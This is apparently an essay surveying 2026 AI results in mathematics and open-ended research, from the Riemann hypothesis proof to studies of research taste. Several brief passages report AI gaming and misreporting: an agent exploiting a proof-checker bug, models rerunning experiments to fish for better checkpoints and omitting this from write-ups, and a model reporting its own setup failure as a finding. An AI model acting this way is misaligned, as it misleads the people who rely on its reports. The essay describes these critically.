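The sum gives an answer only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to almost every other complex number. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, with real parts between 0 and 1, and Riemann hypothesized that all of these have a real part of exactly ½.

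The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The number of primes below x is close to the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is never much more than √x. For x = 1 billion, the estimate misses the true count of 50,847,534 by about 1,700, and the hypothesis implies an error below about 26,000.

In October, OpenAI published an AI-written proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that this limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For primes below 10²⁴, that allows an error of about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full Riemann hypothesis.

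*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a short note in which Alpöge described how he and Claude found the proof. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to apply them. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. In outline, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated m times at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most d/m points.

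A repeated zero is one where the derivative is also zero, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum of length one trillion would need a million. Alpöge said this was the suggestion that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted he had little mastery of some of the mathematics.

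The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a proof could still mislead people if the computer had checked a slightly different theorem or the checking program had a bug. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, ruled out both possibilities within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that they put Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, in a separate file. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

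Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proven unable to accept an invalid proof. This is a valuable safeguard because, in one of the experiments Genewein and colleagues describe, an AI agent had exploited a bug in a proof checker.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks of all 175,187 files. The checks confirmed that the proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. On November 25, Luke Sernau, other colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems that passed six checkers. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original.

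A readable explanation is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it still relies on the Lean code for thirteen of its steps. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives about 6n, because most points have twelve others exactly one unit away (5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25). Other spacings give more, but the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and Erdős conjectured that this was true of every arrangement.

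An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 by finding better arrangements. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that these arrangements have more than n^1.014 pairs for infinitely many values of n. This lower bound exceeds the grids' count only when n is astronomically large, so nobody could draw an example that showed the difference. According to The Decoder, human researchers adapted the method a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

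The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that move points around. For example, take the rule

(x, y) → (x, y + x²)

Subtracting x² from the second number undoes the rule that turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). The rule's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point, is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that polynomials can undo any polynomial rule whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

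In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample that Claude had found. It satisfies the condition on the determinant but sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions. Checking the example requires only routine algebra, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

Finding the counterexample was much harder. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A rough calculation shows why. Three polynomials of degree up to six in three variables have 252 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹²⁰ combinations to try.

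### Whether AI wins by search

A sceptic could still suspect that AI succeeds mainly by trying huge numbers of candidates until one works. That approach suits the search for counterexamples. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more counterexamples from the last days of July, one of which disproved a 153-year-old conjecture. If the sceptic is right, counterexamples should make up a larger share of AI's results than of people's.

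The data in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) point slightly the other way. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The AI share was similar in OpenAI's October release, where Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among 372 problems (21%).

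These figures are strong evidence that AI does more than search for odd examples, but a proof can also come from search. A model might try one known technique after another until a combination works. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". His reaction suggests that AI benefits from knowing techniques from across mathematics, as Don Swanson benefited from reading two medical literatures that specialists kept separate. Human mathematicians also work by trying known techniques in new places, so this kind of search is hardly a lesser way of doing mathematics.

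The same analysis found that AI, or people using it, resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The rate was nearly seventy times the average for those 34 years.

Ranking problems by mentions may favor a problem with a memorable name over a deeper one without a name. But the ranking makes it harder to dismiss the results as a selection of problems that happened to be easy for AI. The Riemann hypothesis answers that objection even better, because people had named it decades in advance as a test of advanced AI.

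### Codes, proteins and algorithms

Results in cryptography can also be checked, because an attack on a code either works or fails. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are keeping the methods secret and have not named the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

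The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had separately reported theoretical flaws in this general kind of cryptography, according to headlines collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

Most widely used codes have never been proved hard to break. People trust them because many able cryptographers, some working for governments, have tried to break them and failed. So when someone finds a new weakness, a whole field had missed it despite strong reasons to look. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a single lucky guess is unlikely to explain the results. But outsiders can't judge how much human effort had gone into attacking the algorithms without knowing which ones they are.

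Software flaws are also quick to check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) credits AI with most of the 2026 increase in reported flaws in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL. Across the paper's sources, increases were generally smaller for more severe flaws, so the rise in the total number overstates the rise in important discoveries.

AlphaFold, a much more specialised system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. One clue comes from comparing related proteins in different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close to each other. AlphaFold learned to combine such clues by training on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades.

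In 2020 AlphaFold took part in a contest to predict protein structures that the organisers knew but had not published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. No person could make such predictions by thinking about a protein's amino acid sequence, so AlphaFold clearly exceeds human ability at this task. It doesn't choose which proteins matter or what to do with their shapes, and its training depended on many experiments that people had already done.

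Algorithm discovery is closer to a researcher's work. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Genewein and colleagues list AlphaEvolve's algorithms among the results that may soon take few resources to produce. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, a computer scores each new version, and the best versions are changed again. This is the kind of search the sceptic has in mind, and it is designed to resemble natural selection.

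OpenAI's October release included a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes time proportional to n log n for n measurements. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the method soon. For a billion measurements, the smaller exponent would reduce the time by less than one part in a trillion. The result matters for theory because it shows that n log n is not the fastest possible time.

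### People, computing power and repeated attempts

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone and stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the process for months. He is right about the guidance, and it would be wrong to count the proof as Claude's independent work. But mathematicians had attempted the problem for 167 years without AI, and Alpöge credits Claude with steps he could not have taken himself.

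One mathematician may have been getting close to solving the same problem without AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who says it is far from ready. If his draft turns out to be correct, the AI proof will be better evidence of AI's speed than of human limits.

Other results also built on human work. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours but relied on earlier research by people, which led to a dispute over credit.

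The October release is better evidence of what AI can do with less help, because OpenAI used a standard procedure for nearly all of it. Leech and colleagues report that the model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems and fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of the problems it attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the 372. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired fourteen others. It published the prompts for only ten results, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the other prompts contained.

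Most mathematicians who attempt a well-known open problem also fail, and their failures rarely appear in print, so a 6% success rate may be better than it sounds. The cost was also modest. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If all 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems. These figures exclude the far larger cost of training the model. They also exclude the cost of the proof about zeros above 7/8, which OpenAI did not produce by the standard procedure.

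Repeated attempts alone can't explain the results, since a weak model would fail even with a million attempts. In late 2025, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI had recently helped with a number of minor problems. Computing power had not grown enough in a year to explain the progress from those problems to the Riemann hypothesis, so the models themselves must have become much better at mathematics.

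People such as Riemann and Erdős posed nearly all the famous problems that AI has solved long before AI existed, and mathematicians already considered them interesting. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but very few are worth attention. He worries that AI is using up the good ones faster than people can replace them. Solving a hard problem involves asking smaller questions along the way, such as what could stand in for a derivative of a whole number. AI has shown that it can ask such questions well when the goal is fixed, but it hasn't yet shown that it can set a goal that occupies mathematicians for a century.

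### Neglected by evolution or easy to grade

The argument from selection implies that AI should surpass people in mathematics early, because mathematics is far from anything foragers needed. But mathematics, like chess, is also easy to grade, which would explain the results equally well. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, favours the second explanation and expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

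The two explanations can both be true. Easy grading explains how developers could make AI so good at proofs, and a lack of evolutionary selection for mathematical ability would explain why people were not already as good. Mathematicians have been able to check one another's proofs for more than two thousand years, so a lack of feedback did not hold them back. The results establish that it is possible to be better at mathematics than the best human mathematicians. They don't show whether humans fell short of what is possible because evolution never selected for mathematical ability, or because any human-sized brain has too little memory and too short a life.

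To separate the explanations, researchers need tasks on which they disagree:

| | Easy to grade | Hard to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Little selection for it | Proving a given conjecture | Choosing a conjecture worth proving |
| Strong selection for it | Recognising objects in photographs | Working out what a stranger intends |

AI should do well at proving a given conjecture whether its advantage comes from people's lack of evolutionary preparation for the work or from the fact that the work can be graded. Object recognition supports the grading explanation, because people inherited excellent vision, yet computers have surpassed a trained person at it. Choosing a conjecture is as remote from foraging as proving one, so if a lack of evolutionary preparation were enough, AI should be far ahead of people at that too. So far it isn't, though companies have had more reason to work on famous problems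 than to ask their models for new ones.

OpenAI could provide another test by publishing its success rates for each branch of mathematics. Foragers needed a good sense of space, so the evolutionary explanation suggests that AI's lead should be smaller in geometry than in algebra. If only grading matters, the lead should be about the same in all branches where Lean can check proofs equally well. The comparison would have to allow for how much text about each branch was in the model's training data. It would also be less decisive if professional mathematicians use the same abilities for geometry and algebra, as Amalric and Dehaene's brain scans suggest.

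A cleaner experiment would use two invented puzzles that people find equally strange and hard. Developers would train one copy of a model on the first puzzle with an automatic score, and another copy on the second with only examples of people's attempts. If both copies soon surpassed practised human players, automatic scoring would matter less than it now seems to. If only the scored copy did, a task being unfamiliar to people would not be enough to give AI the advantage.

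## AI performance in open-ended research

In open-ended research, no proof checker can settle whether the work has succeeded, so someone has to choose the question, decide what would count as an answer and judge whether the work has found one. In 2026 several groups compared AI with people at parts of this process. AI beat recruited experts in one experiment, but in another most models did no better than guessing. The experiments differed in how much of these decisions they left open, and AI generally did best when it still had a score to aim for.

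### Choosing experiments with a score to aim at

AI's best result comes from TasteVal, the test in which models plan experiments but leave the coding to another model. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each planner, human or AI, up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in all. They compared planners by the computing time each needed to reach the same score:

M = expert's computing time / model's computing time

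M is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, M is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average M of 2.3, so it needed less than half the experts' computing time.

The experts had relevant research experience and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. But there were 24 experts across eight tasks, so Opus 5.5 was competing with the best of about three people on each task. The experts also couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Results varied so much between tasks that the plausible range for M runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

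M measures how efficiently a planner uses experiments, not how good its final result is. The best models' M has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The ratio of their final scores to the experts' has grown more slowly, doubling about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

Opus 5.5's attempts were also cheaper, averaging $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. For the price of one expert attempt, an operator could run Opus 5.5 about 30 times and keep the best-scoring attempt. This is possible because a TasteVal submission typically takes less than ten minutes to score.

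*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a set of tasks that AI agents built from 1,000 machine-learning papers. The agents reproduced each paper's method and recorded its score. Other AI systems then tried to beat that score, starting either from the paper's method or from the problem alone. Leading systems surpassed the human method 74% of the time.

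That 74% figure probably makes AI look better than it is. Researchers who start from a published method usually expect to improve on it, and any overall gain counts as a win, however small. Lu and colleagues also favoured papers that needed few resources to reproduce, and the agents often shrank the experiments further. In one task, a method for recognising images had to work on only 50 of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet collection. The published method had been designed for the full problem, while the AI could adapt its own to the smaller version. The result is good evidence that AI can make small improvements to existing methods in many areas of machine learning, but weaker evidence that it is a better researcher than the papers' authors.

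Lu and colleagues also used the tasks to train a small model, rewarding it according to how well its ideas performed in real experiments. A stronger model implemented the ideas. On a typical task it had not seen in training, the small model's ideas did about as well as those of leading models. Developers can therefore train at least one part of research taste directly, if the experiments are quick and produce a score.

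### Inventing a method

Neither result required much invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the AI planners' final submissions by how new they were. Some followed a known recipe, some combined published methods, and some substantially changed a published method. None contained a major component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined published methods, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent such a component.

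Epoch AI gave two models much more computing time, 3,000 chip-hours each, but no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked them to develop a new training technique and compared the results with a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% by a more generous assessment, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Sol's technique also made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work.

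Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so even a useless method will seem to work. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Anyone who relied on such an AI researcher would have to check all its work, which would use up much of the time it saved.

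Two newer models probably had the paper in their training data but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly rebuilding the human technique without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to do the same but stopped after several disappointing experiments. A lack of ideas therefore can't be the only problem.

However, this comparison holds AI to a high standard, because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already succeeded. Most human teams that set out to invent a training method don't produce one as good, and no human team attempted the task under the same conditions. The experiment shows that these models couldn't match a good recent invention on demand, but leaves open how they compare with a typical researcher.

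Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result when it let several models do research on their own without the internet. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

### From a question to a finished paper

Researchers usually have to build their own measure of success, and Jaffe and Sherburn tested how AI performs when it has to do the same. They rewrote four of their tasks so that the planner knew a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5's M fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the comparison understates how the models would do against people in the same position.

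The drop in AI's performance without a visible score is still relevant to whether AI succeeds at tasks that humans did not evolve to do or at tasks that are easy to grade. Humans did not evolve to train neural networks with or without a score, so the evolutionary explanation alone does not explain why AI's performance halved. However, removing the score might hurt people's performance just as much, and nobody has tested this.

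In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on much more open-ended tasks. They found two teams with unpublished papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credits for experiments. Each team then reviewed the agent's paper on the question that the team had spent months studying.

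The two papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, found no effect and presented that as a discovery, even though a test that is too small will usually miss a real effect.

The agents also managed their time badly. Each dropped its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and spent less than half its model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They gave up early on good ideas and stuck with poor ones, which suggests that they lacked the judgement to know when to persist.

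Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Ordinary conference reviews are unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But a score of 1 or 2 out of 6 from confident specialists is well below borderline. Most of the same failures also appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software.

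Some AI-written papers have passed blind review. In 2025, a paper written by the company Sakana's AI system passed review for a conference workshop, and the company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted by a major language-research conference. These acceptances are hard to interpret because a company can submit many papers and announce only the successes. People also helped prepare Zochi's manuscript.

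Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score of 100% as meaning that the group would be happy to hand the task over. The two leading models averaged 65%. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

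Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models in the November round met the standard for an employee on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to decide when its research is finished.

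### Judging proposals

A researcher with good taste should be able to tell a promising proposal from a poor one before anyone runs an experiment. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using AI safety research proposals written by an AI model. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

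Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. On these pairs, researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher whose scores were used to select the pair 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

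The filter raises the estimate for people, since Baig and colleagues chose the pairs partly because a person felt sure about them. The sample is also small, so each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points. Even so, AI did worse than people here, partly because the order of the proposals affected its judgments. Swapping two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points, and the models most affected by order tended to do worst.

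Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 correctly judged 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it did far worse on the 18 pairs from the same question. Developers may be able to fix this bias more easily than a general lack of judgement.

### Why the two tests of taste disagree

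Claude Opus 5 was about level with the experts on four TasteVal tasks but close to chance on TASTE, so the fact that different models led the two tests doesn't explain why the results differ.

One difference is that planners in TasteVal get feedback, while the model in TASTE has to choose between two proposals without seeing any results. A TasteVal planner that backs a bad idea finds out within hours and can try something else. If each idea had a 10% chance of working, a planner that tested 20 independent ideas would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one that works, even if it couldn't tell in advance which one. A good planner does better than this by learning from each result.

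The tests also measure success differently. In TasteVal, an idea succeeds if it raises the score, while in TASTE, a preference is correct if it matches a researcher's, which depends partly on whether the researcher thinks a question is worth asking. TasteVal doesn't test that judgment, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. AI could therefore be better than people at choosing the next experiment but worse at judging whether a project is worth pursuing.

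### Measuring judgement better than people's

TASTE could not have shown that a model's taste was much better than the researchers'. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher independently recognises it with probability a. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement of 77% implies that a researcher picks the better proposal about 87% of the time (a ≈ 0.87). A perfect judge would therefore match a researcher's preference only about 87% of the time, and the other 13% would be counted as the judge's mistakes even though the researcher was wrong.

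Shared mistakes would make the problem worse. If every researcher were wrong about the same quarter of the pairs, perhaps because of a fashion in the field, and overall agreement were still 77%, a perfect judge would score only about 61%, almost exactly what Fable 5 scored. The score alone can't rule out that Fable 5 is a perfect judge, but this is very unlikely because its results depended so much on whether the two proposals answered the same question.

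It would be better to test judgement against what actually happens. Jaffe and Sherburn did this by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. Some error is unavoidable because identical experiments give slightly different results, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimated its size by repeating some of them. The best models' errors were about halfway between this minimum and the error from guessing that each experiment would score the same as the one before it. A model could keep improving on this test after it had passed every human forecaster, but we can learn little from the test about which experiments are worth running.

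Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, were able to compare people's opinions of theories with how well the theories predicted data. They asked 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and researchers, and 25 AI models to explain why some academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality and others don't. The participants predicted which features of a paper would matter most, which pairs of features would matter in combination, and in which direction. Li and colleagues compared each set of predictions p with the measured pattern m:

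score = Σ pᵢmᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σmᵢ²)

A score of 1 means the predictions match the pattern perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated to it, and −1 means they are exactly opposite.

The average AI model outscored the average person on two of the four tasks. It scored 0.62 on single features that predict discussion of gender inequality, while people scored 0.58. Its largest lead was on pairs of features in the papers on race, where it scored 0.40 and people scored 0.13. That lead is unsurprising, because people find it hard to relate several variables at once. But people and AI scored about the same on single features for race, and both were close to chance on pairs for gender.

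Raters who didn't know which theories came from an AI thought the AI ones were better. The AI theories had more causes and hidden variables, but more elaborate theories didn't make better predictions. Even blind ratings can therefore be misleading, and training models to score well on these ratings would have taught them to add complexity that didn't improve predictions.

In Li and colleagues' study, people's combined predictions about single features for race scored 0.58 and AI's scored 0.48, although the average individual scores were almost the same. People's predictions were more varied, so more of their mistakes cancelled out. People still had the advantage when the groups were the same size. For pairs of features for race, the combined AI predictions scored higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

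The study is a limited comparison of AI and experts. Only 17 of the 73 people had published on racial or gender inequality, and the task was to predict correlations in academic writing, which may be weak evidence about the causes of inequality. AI models also revised their theories more readily than the people did after seeing the results. This could reflect open-mindedness, but changing a theory to fit every result doesn't necessarily improve it.

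Measuring AI research ability is becoming harder for other reasons too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this problem at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. An expert can often recognise a bad paper in an afternoon, but may need months to find out whether one that looks excellent is right.

### A finding in molecular biology

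All these comparisons involve work done on a computer. Laboratory science takes longer, and the best-known AI result of 2026 in that area has no human comparison group. On September 23, Anthropic announced that a molecular-biology laboratory it had set up that year had made its first discovery. AI agents there read papers and propose hypotheses, which human scientists then test.

MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a system of 950 Claude agents that worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern near the gene for a known enzyme in libraries of millions of DNA sequences. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before, and compared it to the pattern that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

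The comparison annoyed some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Other critics pointed to earlier research and thought Anthropic had exaggerated. The history of CRISPR supports the first complaint. Researchers in Japan noticed its unusual repeats in 1987. Many people then had to work out what the repeats were for, and no one showed that the system could cut DNA at a chosen place until 2012.

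There is also a dispute about who made the discovery. AI companies tend to present their systems as discoverers, while some observers see them as tools, like microscopes, in a process that depends on many people. In this case, people had collected the sequences and identified the enzyme, and they were responsible for the experiments. The agents picked out one pattern from a huge amount of data. That is useful because a laboratory can test only a few candidates, and choosing them well is part of research taste.

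The comparison with human researchers depends less on who gets the credit than on what people could have done without the agents. A biologist with the same libraries and ordinary search software might have found the pattern in a week, or might never have looked there. Humans probably evolved to notice oddities, but no forager had to look for them among millions of sequences. The agents' advantage may have come entirely from how much they could examine. Nobody can tell how good their choice was until experiments show what the pattern does.

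### Parts of research that remain untested

Each study tested only some of the parts of research ability, and people nearly always supplied the question:

| Study | What the AI had to do | What decided success |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose and interpret experiments | A score on hidden data |
| Lu and colleagues | Improve or replace a method and test it | Scores compared with the published method's |
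| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method, test it and write it up | The gain in performance, after checks by people |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Do everything after the choice of question | Reviews by the original authors |
| Hong | Plan and carry out a research group's everyday tasks | The group's standard for employees |
| Baig and colleagues | Choose between two proposals | Agreement with researchers |
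| Li and colleagues | Propose theories and predict data | Agreement with the measured pattern |

Choosing a question is therefore the largest gap. *IdeaTaste* did include this step, and AI agents fell short, but it compared them with whole research communities, which are harder to beat than a single scientist. A fairer test would have AI systems and individual researchers choose problems in the same field, fund a random selection of both, and have people who didn't know the source judge the results several years later. This would be slow and expensive, and the AI systems would be out of date before it finished.

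Nobody has tested whether AI can persist with a problem for years either. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had six days, whereas Hinton had to persist with neural networks for years. The experiments also leave out practical skill, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that an instrument is behaving strangely. Most of the studies concern machine learning, where AI companies have the most reason to improve their models and an experiment may take only a few hours. An ecologist who has to wait until spring for the next result gets far less feedback, and AI has so far done worst where it had little feedback.

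## Whether greater research ability brings faster science

An AI system could be better at research than every human without making science much faster. An ecologist studying spring growth, for example, has to wait for spring regardless of ability. The effect of better researchers depends on how often research is slowed by a lack of ability, and how often by a lack of instruments, patients, computing power or time.

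### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that people's minds are rarely what holds them back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted much of the essay and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that intelligence comes from a brain's interaction with a body, an environment and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and might have known fewer than 5,000 words. People now achieve more because civilisation has given them books, computers and mathematics. He expected civilisation to eventually build AI more intelligent than any individual. But he thought a superhuman AI in a human body would achieve little more than a clever person does, because people with exceptional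 IQs don't have proportionally exceptional achievements.

Yudkowsky replied that even Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so we can learn little from the achievements of geniuses about the effects of much larger differences in brain size or speed. He also pointed out that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. AlphaGo Zero needed experience, but it got enough in three days of playing itself to surpass everything people had learned about Go. Self-play is much less useful, however, in sciences that rely on experiments.

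In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky also guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but their computers did not. If only their computers were 1,000 times faster, it might be at most five times as fast. He therefore agreed with Chollet that other constraints would cancel most of the gain, but he expected the remainder to be enormous.

### Tasks near the limit set by chance

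Greater intelligence may help little with some tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits performance at many important tasks and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't forecast elections and other political events meaningfully better than trained people, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software.

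A common way of scoring forecasts shows how this could be true. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the best possible use of the evidence would give a probability p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose p is 0.7 and a forecaster says 0.6. The average score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect judge of the evidence would score 0.21, which is less than 5% better.

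*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that are "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". But AI would have to beat humans at forecasting by a wide margin to refute the underlying idea, because a narrow lead is what we would expect if both were near the limit.

The limit also depends on the evidence. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, says its four-day forecasts are now as accurate as its one-day forecasts were 30 years ago. Part of the improvement came from better computer models and part from satellites. An AI forecaster might use evidence that people overlook, or it might need new instruments. Luck matters in research, as Sinatra and colleagues found for citations, but scientists can repeat an experiment until chance averages out, which is impossible with an election.

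### A community and its instruments

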